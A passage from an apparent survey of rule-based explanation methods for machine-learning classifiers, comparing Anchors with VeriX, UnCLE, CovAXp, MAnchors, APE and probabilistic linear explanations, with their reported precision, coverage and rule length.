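The VeriX sets are smaller than the anchors, but they cover only much smaller changes to the rest of the image. Anchors replaces the free patches with entirely different content, while VeriX lets a free pixel on a traffic sign change by only half a percent. This limit, ε, largely determines the size of the set. For one handwritten 0, an ε of 1% leaves every pixel free, so the explanation is empty.

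Even with these narrow limits, the sets contain 23% of the pixels of a digit and 35% of those of a sign, too many to read as a list of conditions. In the digits, many of these pixels lie in the background. For example, some pixels on the left and in the middle must be dark to guarantee a prediction of 2, since the digit could otherwise be a 0 or a 3. An anchor made of the most prominent patches would leave these pixels out. The solver's altered images help explain the background pixels by showing which other digit each one rules out.

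The networks in these tests were tiny. The digit network had three layers of ten neurons and an accuracy of 92%, which is low for this dataset. The sign network had two small convolutional layers and distinguished only the ten most common signs. Wu and colleagues also explained networks with about 51,000 and 106,000 neurons, using a faster check that is sometimes inconclusive. VeriX keeps every pixel for which the check is inconclusive, so the guarantee holds but the sets are larger than necessary. One explanation took about half an hour for the smaller network and almost two and a half hours for the larger. A successor, VeriX+, described in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), produces smaller sets in less time. Some of the networks that Kelly and colleagues studied have over a billion parameters.

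### Rules about objects

Another approach is to build rules from things that people recognise. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2024) presents UnCLE, which runs the ordinary Anchors search on objects instead of patches. A model called Segment Anything outlines the objects in a photograph. An image generator then creates altered versions by removing some of the objects, with an instruction to blend the area into the background. The altered photographs look far more natural than collages, and a rule can require the whole truck instead of fragments of its bonnet and wheels.

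Liu and colleagues tested this on 14 combinations of models and datasets, covering text, photographs and questions about photographs. On average, the anchors' coverage rose by 11.2 percentage points and their precision by 13.0 points. Much of the gain in coverage came from text, where coverage rose from about 4% to about 24%. If the average gives all 14 combinations equal weight, coverage on the nine photograph classifiers rose by about seven points, to an average of 28%.

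For Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about photographs, coverage rose from 10.5% to 21.8% and precision from 75.4% to 93.1%. Both precision figures are below the usual 95% threshold, so some of these rules were not anchors in the strict sense, at least on the altered inputs used to measure precision. Coverage still counts altered versions of one photograph.

These rules depend on two further models: Segment Anything, which finds the objects in an image, and an image generator, which removes them. Liu and colleagues checked the generator on photographs in which people had already marked the objects. According to an object detector, 98.1% of the altered versions contained the objects that should have remained and lacked those that should have been removed. This check doesn't test whether Segment Anything finds every object, and no rule can mention an object it misses. When Liu and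 colleagues left out some of the objects, UnCLE held up better than rival methods based on concepts. Replacing the image generator with another made almost no difference.

A vocabulary of objects also can't express everything a network uses. Rules over objects could show that a panda's label depends on bamboo, but not that a label depends on 51 scattered pixels. In that case the rule would name the object that happens to contain the pixels, which would make it easier to read than the patch rule but no more accurate about what the network uses.

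The image rules do not name what the patches show. In the user study, participants saw a photograph with a highlighted area and a statement that the label would stay the same as long as that area remained. They had to decide for themselves what the area showed. When they expected an altered photograph to keep its label, they were right 72% of the time, compared with 64% for participants who saw weights. All the photographs they judged were altered versions of the one in the explanation, so the study did not test whether anyone could apply such a rule to a new picture.

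## Which repairs have been tried, and what do they cost?

For images, UnCLE builds rules from objects instead of patches. On tables and text, researchers have changed the conditions a rule can use, the data it has to fit, the search, and the kind of explanation. The easiest repair is to lower the precision threshold, which requires no new software and usually shortens the search.

### Lowering the precision threshold

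Lowering the threshold helps more for some classifiers than for others. For the majority vote of 101 features, lowering it from 0.95 to 0.85 shortens the rule from 16 predicates to 10 and makes it apply to 64 times as many inputs, but the rule's error rate rises from 4% to 15%. For parity, no threshold above 1/2 shortens the rule.

Accepting slightly lower precision sometimes removes most of a rule's conditions. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* gives an invented example of an approved loan applicant. The rule needs six conditions to guarantee approval, on income, debt, citizenship, employment, credit history and account age. The conditions on income and debt are enough if the reader accepts that the bank refuses 2% of the applicants who meet both.

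The *ReasonX* experiment on the adult data shows a less favourable trade. Lowering the precision threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 raised average coverage from 17.4% to 23.4%. If a rule with average coverage only just meets its threshold, a reader who applies it to 1,000 people gets about 165 predictions right and 9 wrong at 0.95, and about 187 right and 47 wrong at 0.80. The lower threshold therefore adds about 22 correct predictions and 38 errors. This is close to the worst case, because rules are often more precise than the threshold requires. The farm worker's rule found with a threshold of 0.5, for example, was right about 95% of the time.

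Dasgupta and colleagues varied the threshold for boosted trees on six datasets. Higher thresholds made the explanations more reliable but increased the number of distinct explanations, so fewer people shared each one. A lower threshold therefore makes rules easier to read and to check on real cases.

Lowering the threshold also makes other failures worse. About 76% of people in the adult data have low incomes, so at a threshold of 0.75 the empty rule could pass for every low-income prediction. In the review that repeats "very", removing the word from the anchor takes only four copies instead of five at a threshold of 0.90, and three at 0.85. Conflicts can also become more common. Two opposed rules that each cover 10% of people can overlap on up to 4% of people if each is wrong 20% of the time, compared with 1% if each is wrong 5% of the time. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested raising the threshold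 to address conflicts, but that would make the rules longer again.

### Bins that follow the classifier

Some rules need extra predicates because the bins have no edge where the classifier changes its output. In *Improving Anchor-based Explanations*, Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët (2020) placed the edges using the minimum description length principle, which selects the bins that allow the shortest complete description of the classifier's labels.

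Suppose a table lists 100 people in order of age. The classifier predicts a low income for the 50 who are under 33 and a high income for the rest. Recording every label takes 100 bits, but recording one cut at 33 and the label on each side takes only about nine, so the method makes that cut. A second cut at 40 would add bits without saving any, so the method leaves it out. Anchors already had an option that uses the labels to place cuts, but it tends to make more cuts than this method does.

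Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, reports results for four types of classifier. The F1 score in the table combines precision with coverage, which Delaunay measures as a share of the widest coverage possible for that label. A perfect score is 1. These are the results for support vector machines:

| Dataset | Quartile bins: F1 | Quartile bins: length | New bins: F1 | New bins: length |
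|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers | 0.42 | 3.52 | 0.93 | 2.58 |
| Circles (artificial) | 0.46 | 3.69 | 0.87 | 2.39 |
| Moons (artificial) | 0.72 | 2.49 | 0.70 | 2.46 |
| Adult | 0.98 | 6.48 | 0.66 | 7.43 |

The new bins gave much better rules on two of these datasets and made little difference on the third. On the adult data, ordinary quartiles gave shorter rules and higher scores for all four classifiers.

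Some of these figures are hard to believe. To score 0.98, a rule must cover at least 96% of the inputs with its label, and rules of six or seven predicates rarely do that on census data. The Titanic results are also identical for all four classifiers, which is surprising for such different models.

The method also places the cuts in each column separately, so it can miss patterns that depend on two columns together. Suppose a classifier returns 1 when exactly one of two measurements is high. If high and low values are equally common and independent, the share of 1s is the same whether either measurement is high or low. The method therefore makes no cuts, and no rule can then express what the classifier does.

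### Conditions on absent words

For text, Delaunay and his co-authors extended the conditions so that a rule can require a word to be absent. Their version chooses up to 20 words that often occur near the review's words in other texts, and adds some of them at random to each altered copy. With the classifier that labels a review positive unless it contains "refund", the empty rule has a precision of only 1/2 if "refund" is one of the chosen words and appears in half of the copies. The anchor then becomes "no 'refund'". If "refund" is not chosen, the explanation remains blank.

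Delaunay compared absent-word rules with masking on film reviews and on tweets, where the classifier had to predict which of 20 emojis the writer used. On tweets, absent-word rules had F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.95, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for masking, but they were longer, averaging about seven conditions instead of about five. On film reviews, they were shorter, averaging three and a half conditions instead of about five, but F1 scores fell from almost 1 to between 0.79 and 0.98. Each figure is an average over only ten texts.

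The scores are not directly comparable because masking removes words, while the new method only adds them. The original words stay in every altered copy, so the test cannot show which of them the classifier needs. Delaunay's example is a tweet about getting caught in a downpour, and the rule requires "downpour" to be present and "caring" to be absent. Only the second condition can have raised the precision, since every copy contained "downpour". Delaunay leaves to future work a method that both adds and removes words.

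### Ranges without bins

*Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2021) avoids bins. Its method first finds the smallest set of features that preserves the prediction with a given probability, then finds how far each feature can vary.

The method estimates the probability with a random forest. To test a set of features, it sends the input down each tree. At a split on a feature in the set, the input goes left or right as usual. At any other split, it follows both branches. The method then estimates how many of the training rows that share the leaves it reaches have the same prediction. These rows are real, unlike the altered rows in Anchors, so a test of "husband" uses data from actual husbands.

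The method also takes its ranges from the forest's splits. It starts with the small box of feature values around the input and merges it with neighbouring boxes, as long as the estimated probability stays above the threshold everywhere in the enlarged box. This is stricter than Anchors, which only requires a high average over the whole rule, so the exceptions can be concentrated in one corner.

Amoukou and Brunel compared the two methods on random forests for three datasets, which covered criminal defendants (COMPAS), a health survey, and employees who might leave their jobs. Length is the number of features in a rule, and coverage is the share of unseen rows that satisfy it.

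| Dataset | Anchors: length | Anchors: coverage | New rules: length | New rules: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 1.83 | 0.23 | 1.60 | 0.30 |
| Health survey | 1.80 | 0.31 | 1.30 | 0.41 |
| Employees | 0.82 | 0.74 | 1.15 | 0.76 |

The new rules were at least as accurate as anchors on unseen rows (95% to 97%, compared with 92% to 96%). The average of 0.82 for employees means many of those anchors were empty. The largest improvement was among the longest rules. On the health survey, 55 of 991 anchors used more than five features, compared with 4 of 997 new rules. Part of the difference may come from the threshold, since Amoukou and Brunel recommend 0.9 instead of 0.95.

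The new rules were also more stable. The researchers made 50 copies of each of 100 inputs, with changes too small to affect the prediction. Anchors gave an average of 7 to 14 different rules per input, depending on the dataset, while the new method gave 1.1 to 1.5. On the compas data, Anchors gave an average of 7 different rules even when the input did not change.

A drawback of this method is that its rules depend on the forest. If the classifier is a neural network, the forest must be trained to imitate it, and any mistakes the forest makes can end up in the rules. The method also searches only the ten or so features that the forest uses most. For the employee data, this cuts the number of possible feature sets from 134 million to 1,024, but a feature outside those ten can never appear in a rule, even if it decides the prediction for one unusual person.

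Amoukou and Brunel also address the arbitrary choice between equally good rules. They find all the irreducible sets of features that pass and report the fraction that contain each feature. For the review where {"Tastes", "good"} and {"Tastes", "refreshing"} both suffice, "Tastes" would score 1 and the other two words 0.5 each. These scores would show that "Tastes" is essential and that the classifier has alternatives to "good". But they are again weights on individual features, so they don't show which words belong together.

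### Rules that fit a fixed sample

A rule can also mislead because it applies to inputs with a different prediction. Instead of checking every possible input with a solver, Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues only require a rule to hold without exception on a fixed sample of inputs and predictions. They illustrate the idea with nine inputs that have five yes-or-no features, A to E:

| Row | Features equal to 1 | Prediction |
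|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 0 |
| 2 | B, C, D, E | 0 |
| 3 | A, B, D, E | 0 |
| 4 | B, C, D | 0 |
| 5 | A, C, E | 0 |
| 6 | A, C | 0 |
| 7 | A, C, D, E | 1 |
| 8 | A, B, E | 1 |
| 9 | A, B, C, D, E | 1 |

Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues trained a random forest on this table and ran Anchors to explain row 9. Anchors returned the rule that A, B and E are all 1. Row 3 satisfies that rule but has the opposite prediction. The rule that A, C and D are all 1 is equally long, and no row with prediction 0 satisfies it.

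We can find such a rule by listing, for each row with prediction 0, the features on which it differs from row 9. The rule must contain at least one feature from each list, or it will also admit the row that list came from. Row 2 differs only in A and row 3 only in C, so the rule needs both. Row 1 differs in D and E, and row 5 in B and D, so adding D excludes both rows and completes the rule with three features. Without D, the rule would need both B and E, for a total of four.

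Finding the smallest rule in this way is NP-hard, so the team's algorithm, CovAXp, uses a heuristic. It first tries the features that appear in the most lists, with a small bonus for those that row 9 shares with other rows that have the same prediction. It rejects any feature that would make an earlier choice redundant, and backtracks when it gets stuck. In the example, CovAXp starts with E and ends with A, B, C and E. This rule is irreducible, but it is one feature longer than necessary and covers only row 9, while the shorter rule also covers row 7.

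The team then explained ten predictions of a random forest on each of 35 datasets. The averages cover 322 of the 350 predictions, because Anchors or another method ran out of time or memory on the rest.

| | Anchors | CovAXp | Shortest consistent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 4.16 | 2.48 | 2.36 |
| Longest rule | 54 | 7 | 6 |
| Rows with the same prediction covered | 26% | 13% | 10% |
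| Rows with other predictions excluded | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Average time (seconds) | 62 | 0.11 | 1.36 |

CovAXp's rules are shorter on average than anchors but cover half as many rows with the same prediction. A few extremely long anchors probably account for much of the difference in length. On 10 of the 34 datasets in a more detailed comparison, anchors were shorter than even the shortest consistent rules, which is possible only because they allow exceptions.

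The perfect score for excluding other predictions was guaranteed, because the team measured it on the same sample that the rules had to fit. It doesn't measure whether the rules exclude other predictions outside that sample. In the nine-row example, four combinations of features satisfy the rule A, C and D, but the table contains only two of them. The classifier could give the opposite prediction for the other two.

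CovAXp can also allow exceptions. When it had to exclude only 96% of the rows with other predictions, its rules were shorter than anchors on 30 of the 34 datasets. But the precision of such a rule can be lower than 96%. Suppose a sample contains 750 low earners and 250 high earners, and a rule for a high earner covers 50 of the 250. The rule may also admit 4% of the low earners, or 30 people, so its precision could be as low as 63%. For a rare class, this setting can produce short rules that are often wrong.

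### Reusing earlier rules

MAnchors, a search method by Yu and colleagues, saves time by starting from a rule it found for a similar input. Each time it runs the full search, it stores an unfinished rule with a precision of about 0.8. This rule is short and general, so it is more likely than a finished anchor to suit another input.

Suppose the stored text is "This is the best movie that I've ever seen", with the rule {best}, and the next text is "He was really nice today and helped me a lot". If the two texts are similar enough, the program replaces "best" in the rule with "nice", the closest word in the new text. It then adds words in the usual way until the rule's precision reaches 0.95. If no stored text is similar enough, it runs the ordinary search.

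For the Llama model, MAnchors cut the average time per explanation from 513 seconds to 59, so explaining all the texts in the experiment would take about a day and a half. For the other models, which were much faster to query, it only cut the time by about half.

The rules for Llama became slightly worse. Their average length rose 24%, from 4.34 words to 5.39, and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. Yu and colleagues had tuned the settings to keep the increase in length below 25%. The search now begins with words chosen for another text, and a poor start can leave unnecessary words in the final rule. Users can require closer matches, but the program then reuses fewer rules and saves less time. The explanation may also depend on which texts the program has already seen, another source of arbitrary differences between users.

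### Choosing another kind of explanation

When no short rule explains a prediction, a linear explanation, which gives each feature a weight, may work better. *When Should We Use Linear Explanations?* (2022), which Delaunay extends in his thesis, introduces APE, a method for choosing between a rule and a linear explanation. APE first looks for the smallest change to the input that flips the prediction. It then generates more inputs around the altered one, in a region large enough to include the original, and sorts them by whether they receive the original label.

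APE then tests whether the inputs on each side of the boundary form a single cluster, and whether every input's nearest neighbour has the same label, which is a quick sign that a straight boundary could separate the two groups. If both tests pass, APE returns a linear explanation. Otherwise it returns an anchor or a small decision tree, along with examples of changes that would flip the prediction. For a 25-year-old man in second class on the Titanic, it returned the rule "male and no children" for the prediction that he died. It also showed that the model would have predicted survival if he had been a woman or had had two children.

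On the tabular data, linear explanations matched the classifier better when they passed the tests, with an average accuracy 0.124 higher. Choosing between the two forms gave an average accuracy 0.21 higher than always using a linear method. But on the adult data, even the linear explanations that passed agreed with the classifier on only 33% to 68% of the generated inputs, depending on the type of classifier.

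The tests can help with one cause of long rules, a slanted boundary between two simple groups, because APE would then usually return weights instead of a rule. But they don't check whether a short rule exists. When the boundary is complicated, APE returns a rule by default, even one that needs nine predicates. Delaunay suggests that future versions also test whether a rule is suitable.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* combines the two forms. The user sets a maximum number of features, and the method gives each a weight so that the weighted sum equals the model's output for the input. In one example, a bank offers an applicant an interest rate of 8%. A low debt ratio takes 3 percentage points off the rate and a short credit history adds 11. A rule would list the same two facts without showing that one lowers the rate and the other raises it.

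Such an explanation applies to every input with the same weighted sum, so it can cover more inputs than a rule does. If two conditions have equal weight, an applicant who meets only the first has the same sum as one who meets only the second, and one explanation can cover both. The reader has to calculate the sum for a new case to find out whether the explanation applies.

Finding the best weights is as hard in theory as finding the best rule, so the method minimises a simpler error, and there is a proven limit on how much larger the real error can be. With five features, each set by a coin toss, the real error can be up to 32 times the simpler one. This factor falls to 1.9 if each feature changes with a probability of only 12%, but the explanation then describes only inputs close to the original. In experiments, the method's explanations predicted the model's output more reliably than LIME's,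 but the paper does not compare them with anchors.
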